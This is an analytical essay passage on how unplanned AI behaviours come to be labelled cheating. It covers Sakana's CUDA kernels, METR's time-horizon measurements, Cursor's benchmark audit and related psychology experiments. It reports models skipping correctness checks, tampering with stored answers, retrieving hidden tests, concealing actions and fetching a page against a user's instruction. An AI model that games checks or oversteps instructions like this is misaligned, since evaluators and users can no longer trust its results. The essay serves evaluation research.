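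The launch post and the system card for Opus 5 also differ in how they describe the model doing more than the user asked. In the launch post, Anthropic praises the model for fixing an edge case that a community repair had missed. In the system card, it reports that the model "frequently suffered from scope creep" in training, adding fixes, tests and files that nobody had requested. The edge-case fix may well have been within the task, since the model's job was to fix the bug. But the same tendency could produce both behaviours, and someone deciding whether to buy the model is likely to read only the launch post.

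Extra work lowered the model's score on FrontierCode, a coding benchmark that penalizes changes beyond the task even when they are helpful. The scores mostly recovered when Anthropic told the model to stay within scope, just as a clearer instruction had largely solved the airline problem. This time Anthropic left the benchmark unchanged and published the lower scores.

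## Sakana AI's speed-up and METR's time horizon: numbers that depend on the label

Anthropic's corrected airline scores combine the effect of the loopholes with the effect of other fixes. Three evaluations of AI systems that write code show more clearly how much a reported result can depend on what people count as cheating.

### Sakana AI's fast programs

The Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system called the AI CUDA Engineer on 20 February 2025. CUDA is Nvidia's platform for programming its graphics chips, and programmers call a small program that runs on such a chip a kernel. Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *The AI CUDA Engineer*, used the 250 tasks of a benchmark called KernelBench, each of them a computation written in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. Language models translated each computation into a kernel and then proposed faster versions, 40 for each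 task. A version counted as correct if its output matched PyTorch's within a tolerance, and its score was

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{\text{PyTorch's running time}}{\text{the kernel's running time}}$$

Sakana AI's method was a kind of digital evolution in which language models supplied the mutations. Only the correctness test required a kernel to do any work, so one that passed without doing it could be extremely fast.

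Sakana claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times for common operations, as Halfacree (2025) reported in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. The median speed-up in Sakana's own figures was much smaller, at 1.34 times across all 250 tasks and 1.52 times across the 186 tasks where the best kernel at least matched PyTorch. The abstract of Sakana's paper gives the 1.52 figure, along with gains of at least 50 times on a few operations.

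Readers who tested the kernels could not confirm the speed-ups, and Sakana gradually changed its description. In a copy of the paper still dated 20 February, Lange and colleagues thank a Twitter user for discovering that the system had found a way to "cheat". A flaw in the evaluation code had let kernels avoid the correctness check "in a small percentage of cases". The abstract of that copy still includes the 50-fold gains.

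Sakana then posted a public correction, dated 22 February in *AI CUDA Engineer*, a page of notes on the wiki service Scrapbox. It replaced the small percentage with "a number of cases" and added that the system could also exploit the benchmark's tasks. Sakana called the behaviour reward hacking, apologized for its "oversight" and promised a revised paper. According to *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, Techmeme's summary of a Nikkei Asia article, Ha expected the real gain to be "closer to the 10% to 100% level". That would make the kernels between 1.1 and 2 times as fast as PyTorch.

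Praise and accusation could appear in the same text. On 24 February, Import AI (2025), the newsletter of Jack Clark, who had co-written OpenAI's post about the CoastRunners boat, repeated the claimed speed-up of 10 to 100 times. A few lines later, after the words "Fun stuff", it called some of the kernels bogus.

In the revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, published in September, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a newer version of the system on 200 of the old tasks. The average speed-up was 3.13, well above a rival system's, but it fell to 1.49 when they excluded the tasks they considered contaminated. Some kernels had reached "fake speedups of 50-120x". A single kernel with a speed-up of 120 adds about 0.6 to the mean of 200 tasks but barely changes the median. On a new benchmark with more varied tests, the best kernels were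 about 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch.

The September figures come from different language models and a new run, so they can't show how much of the February result was false. In those figures, the system either more than triples PyTorch's speed on average or increases it by half, depending on the label.

### What Sakana's "cheating" covers

The speed-ups rightly lost their value, because a kernel that skips the correctness check may not compute the right answer, and nobody can use it however fast it runs. Sakana changed the label after learning that its kernels skipped the check. Babak Hodjat's team had changed a label in the opposite direction, after a full check cleared a solution that looked like an exploit.

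But Lange and colleagues also use "cheating" for things that are harder to condemn, such as leaving out redundant operations. Good programmers do this all the time, since a step that has no effect on the answer only wastes time. It counts as an exploit here because some KernelBench tasks contain redundancy that real programs would not, so the speed-up disappears in practice. The flaw is in the task, and the kernel still gives the right answer.

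*KernelBench v0.1*, a revision of the benchmark by its creators at Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes another such case, in which some programs call existing library code instead of new kernels. An employer who wanted a fast, reliable program might be pleased with that, but KernelBench is supposed to test whether a model can write kernels.

The September paper puts much of the blame on benchmarks with "exploitable loopholes". It also cites Sakana's February paper as a source for the claim that language models cheat in such evaluations. Sakana was now using the behaviour that had inflated its original announcement as a reason to build a better benchmark. Sakana AI now shows the revised abstract at the address of the original announcement, without a headline speed-up.

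People also disagreed about whether Sakana should have noticed the flaw. In the Japanese reactions collected on the Scrapbox page, the AI researcher Shane Gu complained that the company had made a grand announcement without even an intuitive test. Another commenter, Kyo Takano, thought people could have detected the flaw only in hindsight and that Sakana had certainly not intended it.

Takano's warning about hindsight bias is fair and may well apply to the particular flaw in the evaluation code. Gu's complaint doesn't depend on hindsight, though, because a 100-fold speed-up was reason enough for suspicion before anyone knew the cause. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had also already filtered out some KernelBench tasks as trivial or abnormal. Lange and colleagues knew this but kept all 250 tasks so they could compare their results with earlier ones. They wrote that they had checked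 their best kernels for accuracy and for exploitative code.

### Three time horizons for one model

METR later had to decide how to treat cheating in its own measurements. On 26 June 2026, METR (2026) reported three very different values for the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The 50% time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It does not measure how long the model itself keeps running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains.

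To find the horizon, METR gives the model many software tasks of different lengths and fits a curve to its successes and failures. The curve can be written as

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs, $p(t)$ is the model's chance of success, and $\beta$ sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is $h$, because the formula gives exactly one half when $t = h$. Every attempt has to enter the calculation as a success or a failure, or stay out of it, and METR tried all three for the attempts in which it detected cheating:

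| Cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Dropped from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. The upper end of the interval for the 71-hour estimate is more than five years of full-time work, so the data provide no useful upper limit.

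The estimates differ so much because the test has few long tasks. The Decoder reports that only five of the test's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more. Suppose, for illustration, that $\beta$ is 0.6. A horizon of 11.3 hours then means the model succeeds on 45% of 16-hour tasks, and a horizon of 270 hours means it succeeds on 84%. Across five such tasks, the difference is about two successes. A few disputed attempts can therefore move the estimate from a day and a half of work to nearly seven working weeks.

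The confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours reflects the limited number of tasks and attempts, given METR's decision to count cheating as failure. Intervals of this kind do not include uncertainty about the decision itself, which is why both of the other estimates fall outside this range.

Each treatment also relies on a guess about whether the model could have solved the task honestly, which nobody observed. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes that it could not. Counting the attempt as a success gives the model full credit, as if it could. Dropping the attempt would be neutral only if the model cheated equally often on tasks it could and could not solve. METR adds that dropping these attempts left no data for several informative long tasks.

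The usual method is a sensible default for anyone deciding which tasks to hand over to the model, since a program that only appears to work is no use to them. It is a worse guide to what the model can do, because a model may cheat on a task it could have solved. The choice of method also affects the model's rank. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes 11.3 hours as roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and less impressive than Claude Mythos, for which METR had measured at least 16 hours. At 270 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be far ahead of both.

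### How METR decides what is cheating

METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows, instead of solving the task within the expected constraints. In its examples, the model gains access to hidden information about the tests or the expected answer. A disallowed strategy is fairly easy to recognize if the task spells out its rules. The "expected" constraints are harder to identify because they depend on what METR had in mind, as with the Lego brick.

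METR does not describe how it detected the cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol, but METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the methods it used the year before. METR looked for suspiciously high scores. This does not work for pass/fail tasks, so for those METR had another model read the outputs and report suspected reward hacking. Both methods raised many false alarms, and METR used them only to select a small set of attempts for people to review.

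METR also compared the two methods on one set of attempts by an older Claude model. Both methods caught the same two real cases. The model that read the outputs caught two more and the score check caught one more, so they found five cases in total, four by the model and three by the score check. If the methods worked independently, a standard estimate of the true number is $4 \times 3 / 2 = 6$, so both would have missed about one. These counts are very small, and subtle cases are probably hard for both methods to catch, which would make the true number higher. Undetected cheating counts as success, whatever METR's rule is.

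METR detected a higher rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. It adds that the wording of prompts and tasks can influence the rate, so the figure does not depend on the model alone.

METR judged the model's abilities partly from evidence that did not depend on the label. Other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models in software and research tasks. OpenAI had supplied those scores, and its communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR writes that it changed no conclusions because of this review, but acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block some of them.

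METR found some reassurance in the same cheating that spoiled its capability measurement. OpenAI had noticed and shared incidents in which the model cheated or concealed what it had done, and METR took this as a sign that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. A later model that misbehaved much less might worry METR more, because it might have learned to avoid detection.

### Cursor's audit of a coding benchmark

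Removing the shortcut and running the test again is a more direct way to find out whether a model could have solved a task honestly. Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool, did this with SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real bugs that programmers have already fixed. The fixes are often public, so a model with access to the web or to a project's version history may be able to find them.

In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes how Cursor first had a language model audit 731 attempts by Opus 4.8 Max, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on its highest setting. The auditor received the problem and a full record of the agent's actions, but not the pass or fail result, and judged whether the agent had retrieved the known answer. In 63% of the successful attempts, the agent had retrieved the fix rather than derived it. Across all 731 attempts, it had found the fix on the public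 web in 57% and in the project's history in 9%.

Cursor then removed the old history, blocked nearly all internet access and ran the tests again. It also tested its own model, Composer 2.5, and used a second benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual:

| Model | Benchmark | Normal access | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 Max | SWE-bench Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-bench Pro | 74.7% | 54.0% |
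| Opus 4.8 Max | SWE-bench Multilingual | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| Opus 4.6 Max | SWE-bench Multilingual | 76.3% | 76.1% |

The 63% looks less dramatic after the rerun. If Cursor had counted every retrieved solution as a failure, as METR usually does with cheating, Opus 4.8 Max would have scored about 32% on SWE-bench Pro. In the rerun, with restricted access, it scored 73%. The model could apparently solve roughly three-quarters of the tasks on which it had looked up the answer, assuming that it still solved the others and still failed the tasks it had failed before.

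Looking up fixes still exaggerated the progress between models. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 Max led the older Opus 4.6 Max by 14.8 points with normal access and by 6 with restricted access. The word "swamping" in Jain's title fits this comparison reasonably well, although a real gain remains. The OpenAI models in the study generally lost less from the restriction than the newest Claude models did.

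Jain reports no human check of the auditor's verdicts, and METR's experience suggests that such a check matters. NIST, the US standards agency, also recommends that evaluators review transcripts for cheating, with AI tools to help with the volume. The drop in scores does not depend on the auditor, but blocking the web also removes documentation and other legitimate help, which may explain some of the drop. Jain notes that the results vary with the prompt, and that models tried to retrieve answers more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping. SWE-bench has since removed the later history from its test environments, but Cursor's copies still contained it.

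Cursor also has a commercial interest, since it sells coding tools and the post recommends the company's own benchmark, CursorBench, which uses code that is not public. But Cursor's model, Composer 2.5, lost the most on SWE-bench Pro, and on SWE-bench Multilingual it fell from ninth place to last among the 18 entries that Jain lists. Cursor is therefore unlikely to have published the results only to make its rivals look bad.

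### When looking up an answer is resourceful

A programmer who finds and uses an existing fix for a bug has usually done a good job. The maintainers of a project know it better than a newcomer does, and their fix has probably had more testing. In one of Cursor's examples, the agent could not reproduce a bug because the installed copy of the program was newer than the fix. It concluded that somebody must have solved the problem, so it searched for the solution. Most people would call that good detective work if a programmer did it at work.

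Some lookups also probably fall outside METR's definition of cheating. Cursor's normal setup gave the agent web access and the project's history, so searching the web did not exploit a bug, and Jain mentions no instruction against using either. But an agent also obtained hidden tests and wrote code that returned the expected message. This is different because such code can pass the test without fixing anything, which would fail a user as well as an evaluator.

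Jain agrees that some evaluations should allow broad access, because using the context of a real project may be part of the skill they test. He objects to access that "changes what the score means". A company might read a score of 87% as the chance that the model will fix the company's own bugs, but most of those have no published fix to find, so 73% is the better guide. The 87% would be more useful to someone who maintains old copies of public software, where others have already fixed many of the bugs.

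The same search can therefore be both "resourceful" and "reward hacking", because the agent can find a clever way to get a bug fixed while its score is a misleading guide to how it will do on new bugs. Jain advises evaluators to decide which behaviour they want to measure, design the test around it and report the setup with the score. If Cursor had told the agent not to look for published fixes, looking one up would also have broken an instruction, as Claude Opus 5 did when it fetched a web page in a way its user had forbidden.

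## Experiments on judging people and machines by results

Most of the people who named the behaviours in these cases already knew the results when they chose a word. Psychologists can isolate the effect of a result by giving different groups of readers the same account with different endings, so that only the ending can explain a consistent difference between the groups' judgements. They have done this with human decisions since the 1970s, and more recently with decisions by machines.

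### A war with four endings

Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of his 1975 paper, reports an experiment in which Israeli students read a short passage about a real but unfamiliar event. One passage dealt with the campaign that the British began in 1814 against the Gurkhas of Nepal, a small force fighting in mountains that suited its raids. The questionnaire listed four possible outcomes. One group of students learned nothing about the result. Each of four other groups read an extra sentence that presented one of the outcomes as what had really happened, and only one of these sentences was true. All the students then estimated from the passage how probable each outcome had been. These are the averages for groups of 20:

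| Outcome | Students who knew no result | Students who believed this was the result |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, using four events and several classes, giving 24 comparisons like the four in the table. The estimate rose in all 24, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Learning that an outcome had happened roughly doubled the odds students gave it, and the effect was larger for outcomes that had seemed unlikely.

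The ending also changed how relevant the students found the evidence. The passage mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp setbacks. In one class, students rated the relevance of this fact at 5.8 on a seven-point scale if they believed the British had won, and at 4.1 if they believed the Gurkhas had. Readers of the Lego story may likewise find the bottom face of the brick more relevant once they know that the arm turned the brick over.

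Fischhoff acknowledges that some of the increase could be reasonable. A victory is evidence of an army's strength, and nobody can calculate the correct probability for a unique war. Two further experiments largely avoid this difficulty by asking what people without the result would have answered, which he could compare with such people's actual answers. In one, 80 students learned an outcome and had to respond as if they had not known it. In the other, which had 94 students, those who learned an outcome had to guess what students elsewhere had answered without it. Both groups overestimated the probability of the reported outcome, by 9.2 and 8.7 points respectively. The second task is close to what critics do when they say that a designer should have seen an exploit coming.

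### How well the finding has held up

Attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an effect of $d = 0.60$, where $d$ is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. The other two attempts failed. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study*, tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, with a pooled effect of 0.12. The printed interval for that effect runs from 0.07 to 0.37, but such intervals are normally centred on the estimate, so one of the numbers is probably a misprint. The two failures may not be independent, since both studies added a measure of depressive symptoms and reported the result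 in nearly the same words.

Reviews that pool many studies put the bias between these extremes. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average $d$ of 0.39. At that size, a person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than a person who doesn't about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) had earlier pooled 122 studies in *The hindsight bias* and found a correlation of 0.17, equivalent to a $d$ of about 0.35 for two equal groups. They called the effect small, and estimated that the bias might change the decisions of between 0% and 27% of people, depending on the task and the kind of information.

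Surprise at scientific results is subject to the same bias. Slovic and Fischhoff (1977) described experiments to people and told only some of them the results. Those who knew a result thought it more likely than those who didn't. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* records one replication, also by Chen and colleagues, who tested 608 people and found a $d$ of 0.40. These findings are good support for Lehman and colleagues' warning to readers of their anecdotes.

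### The same operation, with a good and a bad result

Fischhoff's students judged how likely a result had been, while Baron and Hershey asked students how good a decision had been. In one case, a man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and lengthen his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. His doctor decides to operate, and the man recovers in one version and dies in the other.

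The students rated the decision higher when the man lived, although the risk was 8% in both versions. Those Baron and Hershey asked about this felt the result should not count. The students therefore broke a rule they accepted, which makes their ratings harder to defend as a considered view about decisions.

The first of these experiments had only 20 participants, each of whom judged both versions. People who notice that two cases differ only in their endings may try to rate them alike, or may guess that the experimenter is looking for a difference. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues registered their plan in advance and repeated the experiment with 692 people recruited online, each of whom saw only one ending. They found the bias again.

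### Harm that looks intentional

The word "cheating" implies an intent to get round a rule, and neither the probability estimates nor the ratings of decisions measure intent. In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe showed that whether people see an effect as intentional can depend on whether the effect was good or bad.

Knobe gave each of 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two stories. In both, a vice-president tells the chairman of the board that a new programme will increase profits and also affect the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about the environment and wants as much profit as possible, and the programme goes ahead. In one story it harms the environment, and 82% of readers said the chairman had harmed it intentionally. In the other it helps the environment, and only 23% said he had helped it intentionally.

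The chairman's aim and indifference are the same in both stories, so the difference in the answers comes from the kind of effect. The chairman knew about the effect beforehand, so, unlike the man's death in the medical case, it was not a matter of luck. One can argue that he had to set aside a reason against the programme only in the first story, and that this is what people mean by harming something intentionally. If so, the answers reflect how people use the word "intentionally" and need not be a mistake.

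If people judge AI systems in the same way, they will be more likely to see a shortcut as deliberate, and so to call it "cheating", when it does damage than when it helps. But people may not attribute intentions to machines as they do to a chairman.

### People and machines in the same story

Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021), in *How Humans Judge Machines*, wrote dozens of scenarios in two versions, one with a person and one with a machine doing the same thing. They randomly assigned 5,904 people in the United States to one version or the other, with about 150 to 200 people for each. Participants judged, among other things, how harmful, intentional and morally wrong the action was.

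One set of scenarios also varied the result. In it, a tsunami is approaching a town of 10,000 people, and a politician or an algorithm can either save half the town for certain or try to save everyone with a 50% chance of success. On average, 5,000 people survive either way. Some readers learned that the decision maker took the risk and everyone lived, others that the risk failed and many people died, and others that the decision maker chose the safe option.

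After the failure, readers rated the politician much more favourably than the algorithm and saw the algorithm's action as more harmful, although they thought the two actions were equally intentional. On average, they placed the politician's failed gamble on the "right" side of the moral scale and the algorithm's on the "wrong" side. After the success, they again rated the politician much more favourably. The ratings were almost the same when the decision maker took the safe option. Hidalgo and colleagues got similar results with a forest fire and a hurricane.

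They sum up their findings by saying that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. The tsunami scenario fits the first half well, since the politician got credit for trying to save everyone, but it fits the second half less well. If people judged machines only by outcomes and gave them full credit for good ones, they should have rated the algorithm that saved the whole town about as highly as the politician who did so. The algorithm got less credit for the success and more criticism for the failure.

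The scenario in this literature closest to the AI cases involves a record label that hires a songwriter, human or AI, to write lyrics for dozens of songs. A journalist then discovers that the songwriter has been plagiarizing lesser-known artists. Readers judged the human's plagiarism as more intentional and slightly more wrong than the AI's, and they shifted some of the responsibility from the AI to the label. Hidalgo and colleagues suggest that people judge humans more harshly than machines when the issue is fairness, and less harshly when it is physical harm.

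People were therefore more lenient towards the machine in a case of copying, the opposite of what one would expect if they were eager to call machines cheats. But the scenario already described the behaviour as plagiarizing, so the experiment can't show when readers would choose such a word themselves. It also didn't include a version in which the copying pleased everyone.

### The model behind the slogan

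The summary about intentions and outcomes comes from a statistical model that Hidalgo and colleagues fitted to more than 27,000 responses. It predicts how wrong a reader will find an action from how harmful and how intentional the same reader found it:

$$W = B_1 H + B_2 I + B_3 HI$$

Here $W$ is wrongness, from 0 for extremely right to 1 for extremely wrong, while $H$ and $I$ are harm and intention, from 0 for none to 1 for the most possible. The last term lets harm count for more when the action seems intentional. The full model also allows for readers who are stricter or more lenient than others. Hidalgo and colleagues estimated the three coefficients separately for machines and humans, and the coefficients imply these increases in wrongness:

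| Change in the action | Machine | Human |
|---|---|---|
| From no harm to the greatest harm, by accident | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| From no harm to the greatest harm, fully intended | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| From accident to full intention, with the greatest harm | 0.14 | 0.35 |

People judge accidental harm almost twice as harshly when a machine causes it as when a person does. They judge fully intended harm about equally harshly in both cases. When the harm is serious, intention makes their judgement of a person much harsher but their judgement of a machine only a little harsher.

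The slogan still exaggerates the contrast. For both humans and machines, intention alone explained at most 2% of the variation in wrongness, while harm alone explained more than 40%. It would be more accurate to say that people judge humans by harm and intention together, and machines mostly by harm.

The model also depends on an assumption that Hidalgo and colleagues themselves call "heroic", meaning that they use it knowing it is untrue. It takes harm and intention as given, but readers' views of both changed depending on whether they read about a person or a machine. The word "outcomes" is also a problem, because $H$ measures how harmful the action seemed to the reader, and somebody who already disapproves of an action may rate it as more harmful for that reason. The model is therefore weaker evidence about results than the tsunami scenarios, in which the result itself changed.

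### Machines that seem able to plan

If people judge machines differently because they see them as a different kind of thing, describing a machine as more like a person should narrow the gap. Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022) tested this in *Why people judge humans differently from machines* with 625 people in the United Kingdom. Participants read about a character called Alice, who was described to some as a human and to others as one of four kinds of machine. The four descriptions varied in whether Alice had agency, the ability to plan and act, and whether she had experience, the ability to feel things such as pain or guilt. Participants then judged her conduct in nine scenarios, including the tsunami and the plagiarized lyrics.

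The results mostly agreed with those of the 2021 book, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a set of over 80 experiments, but the differences between humans and machines were smaller. Agency affected judgements, but experience did not do so reliably. At the median level of intention, moving from no harm to the greatest harm raised judged wrongness by 0.38 for machines with little agency, 0.28 for machines with a lot of it and 0.25 for humans. Averaged over all levels of harm and intention, the gap between judgements of machines and humans shrank from 0.068 to 0.030 on a scale from 0 to 1.

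These differences are small, and Zhang and colleagues calculated them after dropping every coefficient that was not significant in both versions of their analysis. Harm and intention explained only 27% of the variation in judgements of machines, compared with 51% for humans, so much of what people thought of the machines depended on other things.

Even so, Zhang and colleagues warn that a marketing team could reword its description of a machine to steer the public towards one way of judging it. Anthropic described Claude Opus 4.5 in both of the ways tested here. It attributed the airline workaround to empathy, which suggests experience, and printed the model's step-by-step plan, which suggests agency. If the British results carry over, the plan would do more than the mention of empathy to make readers judge the model by what it seemed to intend.

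### Who gets the blame when a patient dies

*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three studies of blame with 1,153 participants in total. Two of the studies varied the result of a decision by a medical AI system. In the first of these, a woman called Taylor goes to a hospital's emergency room after three days of nausea and discomfort in her left arm. An AI system classifies her as non-critical. She waits eight hours, and then either a doctor examines her and prescribes medication, or she has a heart attack and dies. Participants rated how much blame the AI system, its developer and the hospital each deserved, from 0 to 6.

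The AI system, the developer and the hospital all received more blame when Taylor died. After setting aside the other factors that the study varied, the death accounted for about 2% of the variation in blame for the AI system and about 7% for the hospital. In a second study with 538 people and more versions of the story, the figures were 4% and 8%. The developer's figures were close to the AI system's in both studies.

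The outcome made the least difference to judgements of the machine and its developer. This need not contradict the claim that people judge machines by outcomes, because the two research teams asked different questions. Readers can think a machine's action was very wrong because it did harm and still refuse to blame the machine. The vocabulary for AI behaviour also mixes these judgements, since calling a route an exploit is mainly a criticism of the route and calling the system a cheat is an accusation against the system.

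Whether readers thought a machine could be blamed at all predicted how much they blamed the AI system. Lima and colleagues asked people to explain their ratings and sorted the explanations. Other things being equal, those who pointed to the machine's own role blamed it about 1.8 points more on the seven-point scale, and those who rejected the idea of blaming software blamed it about 1.4 points less. Once the analysis included these attitudes, the patient's death no longer made a significant difference to blame for the machine. The researchers also told some readers that the AI system had learned without explicit rules from its developer, to make it seem more autonomous, but this hardly changed how people saw it.

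The endings of the hospital story do not cleanly test outcome bias, because Taylor's death shows that she was in danger when the system classified her as non-critical, whereas a patient who goes home with medication may have been classified correctly. A reader who blames the system more after the death may have learned that it made a worse mistake. Baron and Hershey largely avoided this problem by stating the risk. The tsunami scenario also gives the odds, though a reader could still suspect that the algorithm had them wrong.

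### Lay readers and the people who name exploits

Nearly all the participants in these experiments were students or members of the public who read a few sentences about strangers. Hidalgo and colleagues defend this method for studying judgments of machines, arguing that people will often learn about machines the same way, through stories in the news or on social media. The results are therefore a fair guide to how readers react to a headline about a boat going round in circles or a program that beats Q\*bert.

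These experiments are a poorer guide to how researchers classify such cases. Babak Hodjat's team could run its suspicious solution on every possible input, and METR can read what a model did in a failed attempt, while participants in the experiments see only a vignette. Researchers also know what they wanted from the system, and may have a paper or a product that depends on the label. But training may not protect them from bias. Fischhoff gave the passage about the near-riot in Atlanta to a class that had taken at least a year of statistics and to one that had taken none, and both showed much the same bias.

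The stories also mostly involve harm, such as crashes, drownings, discrimination and insults to the flag. Few describe a machine that does something unexpected and useful, and none of the experiments asked participants whether an unplanned solution was creative or cheating. The tsunami experiment came closest because one group read about a gamble that succeeded, but the gamble involved choosing between two stated options, not inventing a new one.

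The missing experiment would not be hard to run. Participants could read that an AI system, asked to speed up a program, found an unplanned shortcut that gives a wrong answer in one use out of ten. Some would then read that the customer's first use went well and others that it went badly, and all would judge how creative the shortcut was and whether it was cheating. Stating the aim and the odds would avoid the problem with the hospital story. If the effect were as large as the average for hindsight bias, about 100 participants for each ending would give an 80% chance of detecting it. An effect half that size would need about 400 for each ending. Repeating the experiment with engineers who evaluate AI systems would show whether the people who usually choose the label judge like everyone else.

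## What collections of examples can show about optimizers

Experiments can show how readers react to a story about unexpected AI behaviour, but the stories readers see depend on who collects and publishes them. Many of the best-known ones come from one public spreadsheet.

### Krakovna's list

Victoria Krakovna, who works on AI alignment at Google DeepMind, published the spreadsheet in April 2018. She merged several older lists, including Gwern Branwen's, into one table of 30 examples of specification gaming. Anyone can propose a new entry through an online form. Krakovna and colleagues reported around 60 examples in April 2020, and Krakovna later said there were over 70 in AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*.

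Krakovna selects clear hacks for her collection and leaves out solutions that are merely surprising or poor. Yet she and her colleagues wrote in 2020 that unexpected solutions lie on a spectrum, with no objective way to distinguish desirable ones from undesirable ones, so she has to judge where to draw the line. Krakovna told AI Impacts that with language models it can also be hard to tell whether the model gamed its task or just couldn't do it.

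She made the list partly to persuade people. She writes that people who hear a single example tend to reply that the designer could simply close that loophole, and that this reply is less convincing after 50 examples. One reader thanked her for a different reason. Before the list existed, this reader would make up an example in conversation, confident that it was representative but unsure whether it had ever happened. The list supplied examples that had happened, but it is harder to establish that they are representative, which the reader had taken for granted.

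The length of the list is a poor guide to how common gaming is, because it also depends on publicity. According to a comment in *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a thread on the AI Alignment Forum, a burst of attention brought in a number of new submissions. Entries on a list of failures can also attract admiration. Another comment in the thread describes an agent in a simulated game that learned to move so that the monsters never fired at it, and compares this to "hacking the Matrix to gain superpowers".

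### What each collection leaves out

A list of unwelcome results excludes welcome surprises such as AlphaGo's Move 37, while a company's launch post usually leaves out unwelcome results. Anthropic's post for Claude Opus 5, for example, included the rebuilt machine part but not the forbidden web fetch.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes of both kinds, 16 of them newly documented first-hand accounts. Krakovna is a co-author, as are Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune, who worked on the 2018 collection of anecdotes about digital evolution. One anecdote is about FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes and revises programs while an automatic evaluator scores them. FunSearch produced the largest improvement in 20 years to a known bound in the cap set problem, a puzzle about choosing points in a grid so that no three lie on a line. According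 to Alex Novikov, who worked on it, the system also found the correct answer used for checking, which was held in the computer's memory, and altered it to make the task easier.

The same kind of search therefore produced both a mathematical advance and a tampered test, which is close to a matched pair. But Novikov's account doesn't include how many programs did either, so readers can't tell whether tampering was common or rare.

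Dharna and colleagues conclude that the tendency toward unexpected behaviour is "commonplace" in modern AI. The 26 anecdotes support this well if "commonplace" means that such behaviour turns up in many fields, but they can't show that a large share of systems or runs behave this way, because they don't include the runs in which nothing surprising happened.

### A calculation with invented numbers

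Suppose that laboratories carry out 10,000 training runs, and that 5% of these, or 500, end in a solution nobody planned. Some of the 500 are welcome and the rest are not. People tell others about only a few of them, and the chance that they do so is different for the two kinds. All the numbers here are invented. The table shows three ways things could be:

| | Welcome surprises | Chance of telling | Unwelcome surprises | Chance of telling | Stories told |
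|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 250 | 4% | 250 | 20% | 10 welcome, 50 unwelcome |
| Case B | 400 | 2.5% | 100 | 50% | 10 welcome, 50 unwelcome |
| Case C | 100 | 10% | 400 | 12.5% | 10 welcome, 50 unwelcome |

A reader who counts the stories finds five unwelcome surprises for every welcome one in all three cases. In case B, however, four-fifths of the surprises were welcome, and in case C four-fifths were unwelcome. If $T$ is the number of stories told, $N$ the number of surprises and $q$ the chance of telling, with $u$ for unwelcome and $w$ for welcome, then

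$$\frac{T_u}{T_w} = \frac{N_u}{N_w} \times \frac{q_u}{q_w}$$

The missing figure is the last fraction, which is how many times more likely people are to report an unwelcome surprise than a welcome one. In case B it is 20, and dividing the stories' ratio of 5 by 20 gives the correct ratio of one unwelcome surprise to four welcome ones. To work out that 5% of runs were surprising, the reader would also need the total number of runs and the chance that people report each kind of surprise.

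Nobody has these figures for the published collections. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 of 90 submissions, so about 36% passed the last step, but that doesn't show how many surprises people never submitted. A laboratory could measure the chances by picking 2,000 of its runs at random, sorting the surprises in them and checking which ones later appeared in a paper, talk or list. But the sample would show the ratio directly, so the laboratory wouldn't need the stories to estimate it.

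The formula fails for Krakovna's list because she excludes welcome surprises. This makes $q_w$ zero, so the list would look the same however many welcome surprises optimizers produced.

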